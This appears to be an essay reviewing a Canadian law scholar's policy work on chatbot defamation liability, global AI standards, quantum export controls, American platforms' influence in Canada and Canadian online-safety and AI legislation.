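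The other, "The AI Industry Is Steaming Toward a Legal Iceberg", by the journalist Christopher Mims, appeared in The Wall Street Journal in March 2024. Mims reported that Section 230, the law that shields Wikipedia's host from defamation suits, probably wouldn't protect a company from liability for what its own chatbot writes. He added that laws on defective products might apply too.

Karanicolas discussed the same problem on NPR in June 2024. He said that someone defamed on Facebook can at least sue the person who wrote the post, but a chatbot builds its sentences from millions of sources, so there is no such person. He concluded that responsibility should lie with the chatbot's company, according to WYSO's *If AI provides false information, who takes the blame?* (2024).

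This is a good reason not to give AI companies the immunity that Facebook has. But American defamation law normally requires some fault, and a chatbot's error doesn't by itself prove that the company was at fault. One of the cases the interviewer mentioned involved a man whom a chatbot had falsely accused of embezzlement. In May 2025 a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in that case, partly because the company had warned users about errors and the journalist who received the false claim had not believed it.

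Karanicolas was more convincing when he talked about who bears the cost of harm. If a chatbot tells someone that a poisonous mushroom is safe to eat, either the company pays and passes the expense on to its shareholders and customers, or the victim has to "suck it up". He thought lawmakers could choose different answers for different harms and still leave companies room to innovate. He expected most new laws to come from the states and hoped the states would revise them every couple of years.

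### Copyright

In November 2023 the institute filed a brief supporting Matthew Green, a computer security researcher, in *Green v. Department of Justice*, a challenge to the federal law against breaking digital locks on copyrighted works. The law can apply even when someone wants to use a work in a way copyright allows, such as quoting a film in a review. Green argued that this violated the First Amendment. The federal appeals court in Washington rejected the challenge in August 2024.

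The institute also told the US Copyright Office that works generated purely by AI should not receive copyright. In March 2025, the same appeals court held in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* that copyright law requires a human author.

Student researchers led the drafting of both documents, and McKenna was among the professors who signed the brief. The documents are better evidence of the institute's positions than of Karanicolas's own scholarship.

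### "Challenging Minority Rule"

His main academic essay on AI from these years, *Challenging Minority Rule* (2023), appeared in the UCLA Law Review's online journal. Dalhousie's research directory dates it to May 2023, while the institute's annual report gives 2024. It probably came out between late 2023 and early 2024. *Can AI Standards Have Politics?* (Solow-Niederman, 2024), an essay in the same volume, is cited as 2023 but dated February 2024.

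The United States, the European Union and China are in the best position to shape global AI standards. In *Challenging Minority Rule*, Karanicolas welcomed efforts to write binding rules but argued that these three represent a fairly uniform set of interests. He wanted a wider range of people to help set standards, and considered the views of people in the Global South essential. He called the Global South the Majority World because most people live there, which explains the "minority rule" in the title.

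A law can have effects beyond the place that passed it. If a company sells software for screening job applicants in Germany and Ghana, and the EU requires it to test for bias, maintaining two versions may cost more than selling the tested version everywhere. Ghanaian applicants would then get a product designed around European law. Ghana's parliament might also copy the EU's legislation. Lawyers call this the "Brussels Effect", and *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (Siegmann and Anderljung, 2022) examined how it might work for AI. The "California Effect" is the same idea applied to California, whose strict car-emission rules influenced cars sold elsewhere. American and Chinese standards can also spread through the products their companies export.

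Ghana may benefit from the bias test. But Ghanaians would have had no say in the test, and it could look for the kinds of discrimination that European legislators worry about while missing others, such as discrimination between Ghanaian ethnic groups.

There is some evidence for the imbalance. A review of nearly 500 AI policies, standards and guidelines from 2011 to 2023 found that two-thirds came from the US, Europe or China and only 7 percent from Latin America and Africa, according to Tech Policy Press' *The Dangers of Imposing Global North Approaches to AI Governance*. These figures show who was writing the documents but not how much influence each one had. In *Is There Still a Brussels Effect for Artificial Intelligence?*, Mok (2025) thought that the same three powers were still leading digital governance in 2025, even as power was spreading to other countries.

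Karanicolas wanted binding rules, with more people helping to write them. Some critics of the EU's influence have quite different goals from his. ITIF's *How the Brussels Effect Hinders Innovation in the Global South* (2026) called that influence "regulatory imperialism" and focused especially on the risk that European rules would hold back innovation.

The word "homogeneous" is the weakest part of his case. Bradford's *After the Fall of the American Digital Empire* describes the United States and China as fighting over basic values, with America promoting economic and political freedom and China combining technology with state control. The EU puts more weight on individual rights than either. If these three count as one group, it is hard to imagine a disagreement big enough to separate them.

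Karanicolas could reply that they have similar interests despite their different values. All three have huge markets and can make foreign companies listen. A country that buys nearly all its AI from abroad has different worries, such as whether a product works in its languages and whether anyone will answer its complaints. That seems right to me, but it makes the argument more about power than geography. The Carnegie Endowment similarly observed in 2024 that marginalised people in Europe and North America may suffer many of the same harms from AI as people in the Global South.

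Deciding who should speak for the Majority World is also hard. The simplest reform would be to give its governments more seats, but Karanicolas had shown in his article on India how a government can use technology rules against its critics. He asked for people's perspectives, which could mean including civil society groups and independent experts as well as governments. But agreement may be harder to reach when a standard has to accommodate more values. Solow-Niederman warned that standards may become less useful as a single formula for everyone once people recognise the political choices in them.

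Karanicolas also worked with California, one of the powerful regulators he was writing about. At the journalism hearing, he told the state's senators that they might have a "bigger stick" than the Canadian or Australian governments because so many technology companies are based in California. He encouraged them to learn from other countries before using it.

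## What has he done at Dalhousie University since 2025?

Karanicolas returned to Halifax in January 2025 as a tenured associate professor at the law school where he had trained, and took up the James S. Palmer Chair in Public Policy and Law. Palmer, a Calgary lawyer, graduated from the school in 1952. According to the Schulich School of Law, he, his family and other donors paid for the chair, which dates from 2015. Jocelyn Downie, a health-law scholar known for her work on assisted dying, previously held the chair.

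The chair's holder is supposed to provide "intellectual leadership" and take part in projects that affect public policy and law. The school wants the chair to bring together scholars, students, policymakers and advocates, and Karanicolas had already held three of those four roles. He said he would bring the teaching, research and advocacy of his policy career to his old school. He also said that in technology law, people make policy in unusually many places, including large companies and international bodies as well as governments. Sarah Harding, the dean, thought his experience at Yale and UCLA would help with the chair's policy work. She also expected him to strengthen the school's Law & Technology Institute as new tools changed how lawyers work.

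### Teaching and the Law & Technology Institute

He teaches constitutional law and an Information Policy Lab, according to Dalhousie University. The lab has the same name as the UCLA class in which students did policy research for outside use, and presumably works in much the same way. Constitutional law is relevant to his work on platforms because Canada's Charter of Rights and Freedoms binds governments but not companies such as Facebook. Much of his writing since Yale has been about that difference.

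Karanicolas is a member of the Law & Technology Institute, which publishes the Canadian Journal of Law and Technology and runs public events. According to its Bluesky feed, the institute held a two-panel event on AI and legal practice on 26 February 2025, which Nova Scotia lawyers could count towards their professional training. The Schulich School of Law's research directory lists two presentations by Karanicolas with that date. He gave "AI, Regulation, and the Future of the Legal Profession" alone and "AI and the Practice of Law" with his colleague Anthony Rosborough.

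Practising lawyers had good reason to attend because a year earlier, in *Zhang v. Chen*, a British Columbia judge had ordered a lawyer to pay costs personally for citing two fake cases that ChatGPT had generated.

Karanicolas also seems to have helped organise the institute's first Canadian Technology Law Conference, since the call for papers gave his email address for proposals. The institute moved the conference, whose theme was "Democracy and the Information Society", from August to November 2025 because of a labour dispute at the university. Dalhousie University's *Canadian Technology Law Conference* (2025) advertised a keynote by Sean Fraser, the federal justice minister and a graduate of the school, and a conversation about telecoms competition with a commissioner from the national regulator. A panel on AI and accountability included Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at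 Brown University.

### The quantum divide

He took up his newer subject, quantum policy, before leaving Los Angeles. His Dalhousie profile lists a 2024 grant from the US National Science Foundation called "Responsible Quantum Innovation". In May 2025 UCLA held a day of panels on quantum research and public policy, which the Dalhousie institute also advertised.

Quantum technologies use the behaviour of matter at very small scales. An ordinary computer stores information in bits, each either 0 or 1, while a quantum computer uses qubits, which can be in a combination of the two. This doesn't help with most tasks, but it would make a few calculations vastly faster, including finding the prime factors of a very large number. Much of the encryption that protects banking and government messages depends on that calculation being too slow to be worth trying. A government with a big enough quantum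 computer could therefore read other countries' secrets, including old messages it had copied and stored.

Karanicolas and Alessia Zornetta, a former doctoral fellow at his UCLA institute, wrote an article about who will get quantum computers. It was the first in a series on quantum policy in Just Security, an online journal of law and security, and came out by early May 2025, when a trade publication reported on it (The Quantum Insider's *‘Qubits For Peace’* (2025)). The series' introduction, Just Security's *Governing the Quantum Revolution*, names both as its authors.

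Just Security's *The Digital Divide Meets the Quantum Divide* starts from an old complaint that patents keep the benefits of new technology in rich countries. Karanicolas had made a related complaint about AI standards in "Challenging Minority Rule", where he wanted poorer countries to have a say in the rules. With quantum technology, those countries may also lack access to the equipment.

The main obstacle in the article is export control, the rules under which a government decides what companies may sell abroad:

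- China restricted exports of quantum encryption and of the extreme cooling that some quantum computers need in 2020.
- The United States barred sales to eight Chinese companies in 2021, and in late 2024 began to require licences for quantum hardware, software and complete systems.
- The European Union adopted a common framework in 2021 for technology with both civilian and military uses. France, Spain and the Netherlands added their own limits, which cover systems of more than 34 qubits.

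Governments usually defend these rules as a way to hold back rivals, especially China in the American case. Karanicolas and Zornetta argued that the rules also shut out countries that aren't rivals. If a university in Ghana wanted to buy a 50-qubit computer from a French company, the French limit would apply, even though France didn't write it with Ghana in mind. A university in an allied country could buy one more easily, which is why the article describes access as a set of "concentric circles".

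People can cross borders more easily than machines. Nearly half of the quantum professionals in the United States are foreigners, and about half of the quantum papers by American authors have a foreign co-author. The American government therefore still lets these researchers share information, though it requires careful records. The EU has also dropped an attempt to limit its research programmes to member states and has reached an agreement with Britain. China is instead relying more on its own scientists. A Ghanaian physicist might well find a place in an American laboratory, though Ghana would benefit less than the physicist would.

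The article predicted that countries without access would have communications that were easier to break into, that their companies would miss out on new products, and that they would have to depend on foreigners for protection. It considered a remedy called "Qubits for Peace", modelled on "Atoms for Peace", President Eisenhower's 1953 offer to help other countries with civilian nuclear technology if they gave up military uses. It argued that this was unlikely to work, because no single power could now dictate the terms and poorer countries might refuse to give up a strategic technology. Inspectors would also have trouble telling civilian from military uses, since the same sensor might help with medical imaging or with a weapon. Governments also want to secure their own networks while being able to break into other people's. The article's more modest suggestion was to open existing research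 partnerships to the Global South.

That is probably the right place to start, but the article documents the rules more clearly than their effect. It names no laboratory in a poor country that tried to buy equipment and failed because of an export control. Many could not afford the equipment anyway, so lifting the controls would change little for them. IBM has let outsiders run programs on small quantum computers over the internet since 2016, so the university in Ghana can do some research without importing anything, though it would still depend on a foreign company that could cut off its access.

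The security argument needs a similar qualification, because a country can defend itself against quantum attacks without having a quantum computer. In August 2024 the US standards agency published encryption methods that are designed to resist these attacks, run on ordinary computers and can be used by anyone. A poor government would still struggle to find the staff and money to replace old systems in ministries, banks and power companies before someone can break them. That is a serious disadvantage, but training and money for upgrades would reduce it more than access to quantum hardware would.

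### American platforms as a threat to Canada

In March 2025 Karanicolas turned to Canada's own dependence on foreign technology in "U.S. social media platforms are a national security threat", an article for Policy Options, an online magazine about Canadian public policy. Donald Trump had just imposed tariffs on Canadian goods, and a federal election was coming. In January a public inquiry had reported on interference in Canadian elections by countries such as China and Russia.

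Canada has long protected its media from foreign control. Broadcasters must be Canadian-owned and carry Canadian content, and the country funds a public broadcaster, the CBC. Yet it left social media, where many younger people get their news, almost entirely to American companies. Karanicolas thought Canadians had tolerated this because the United States was a close ally and an open democracy, and because the platforms had mostly avoided taking sides. He believed these conditions no longer held. Elon Musk had made X more partisan, and the heads of Meta and Google seemed to be moving closer to Trump. Karanicolas wrote in Policy Options that they could easily favour a candidate in a Canadian election.

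He gave stronger evidence of the companies' power than of their intentions, and no example of a platform swaying a Canadian vote. He also wrote that Musk had threatened Ukraine's digital infrastructure after Ukraine rejected an American proposal on its minerals, but Reuters had reported in February that American negotiators raised the possibility of cutting off Starlink, Musk's satellite internet service, and Musk denied the report. Even so, a government planning for an election can't wait for proof of manipulation, because the proof may come after people have voted.

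He discussed several responses. The most drastic was to extend the ownership rules for broadcasters to social media, so that American companies would have to sell their Canadian operations or leave. The United States had given TikTok's Chinese owner a similar choice in 2024. But Meta might choose to leave, because it has far less to lose in Canada than TikTok had in the American market, and it had already blocked news in Canada rather than pay publishers for it.

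Canadian ownership would also give Ottawa more influence over the platforms. That is hard to reconcile with Karanicolas's 2016 testimony in Ottawa and his article on India, which both warned against official pressure on platforms. He could answer that Canadian broadcasters have been subject to ownership rules for decades and still criticise the government. But a broadcaster is mostly responsible for what its own journalists say, while a social network carries the opinions of millions of people, and officials will always want some of them removed.

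His second option was to follow the European Union and make platforms more open to public oversight. If X quietly changed its ranking system to favour one party, Canadian users would see more of that party's posts but wouldn't know why. Outside experts with access to the company's data might notice the change. This option fits better with his proposal at Yale for information requests to Facebook, and it would help against manipulation by anyone, including a Canadian owner.

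Karanicolas expected the US government to object to either course, and US pressure did follow. In June 2025, Canada dropped its tax on large digital companies after Trump broke off trade talks over it.

He also wanted Canada to reduce the platforms' power by helping people use alternatives. He suggested that public institutions post more on Mastodon, a network of separately run servers with no single owner, and on Bluesky, which he called "quasi-decentralized". This would be cheap and would not need a new law. But Bluesky is an American company too, so a ministry that moved there from X would still depend on an American host. Mastodon avoids that problem but has far fewer users, so fewer people would see a wildfire warning posted there.

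He wanted more support for Canadian news outlets, especially the CBC, which he called the best defence against foreign misinformation. He found calls to end its public funding "deeply concerning".

### Online safety and AI legislation

In June 2026 the federal government introduced Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, its third attempt at a law on online harms. An earlier bill died when Parliament was prorogued, or suspended, before the 2025 election. The new bill's main addition is a ban on social media for children under 16. The law professor Michael Geist (2026) opposes it because a platform can't keep out a 15-year-old without checking everyone's age, which would put the privacy of tens of millions of Canadians at risk. He also warned of another trade dispute with the United States.

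Karanicolas discussed the legislation in a television interview, probably that month. CTV News titled it *Potential social media restrictions could come with trade-offs*. His message, as summarized in that headline, was more cautious than Geist's outright opposition.

Canada still has no general law on AI. The Artificial Intelligence and Data Act spent nearly three years in Parliament and lapsed with the same prorogation in January 2025. The government's national strategy of June 2026, "AI for All", did not revive it. Stevenson and da Mota, in *Canada Cannot Compete on AI Regulation, but It Can Coordinate It*, argued against another attempt at a comprehensive law. They reasoned that Canada's market is too small to make foreign companies follow its rules, unlike the American, European and Chinese markets. More than 98 percent of Canada's technology firms are small or tiny, and separate Canadian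 rules would add to their costs. They wanted Canada instead to persuade other countries to accept one another's safety assessments, and to write its own rules only for particular needs such as online harms, Indigenous data and government use of AI.

Their starting point is similar to that of "Challenging Minority Rule". On this view, Canada has something in common with Ghana, although Canada is rich and belongs to the G7. Their conclusion is also similar to Karanicolas's 2024 advice to California, which was to write rules for particular uses of AI instead of one law for all AI. But California has much more power over technology companies than Canada does.
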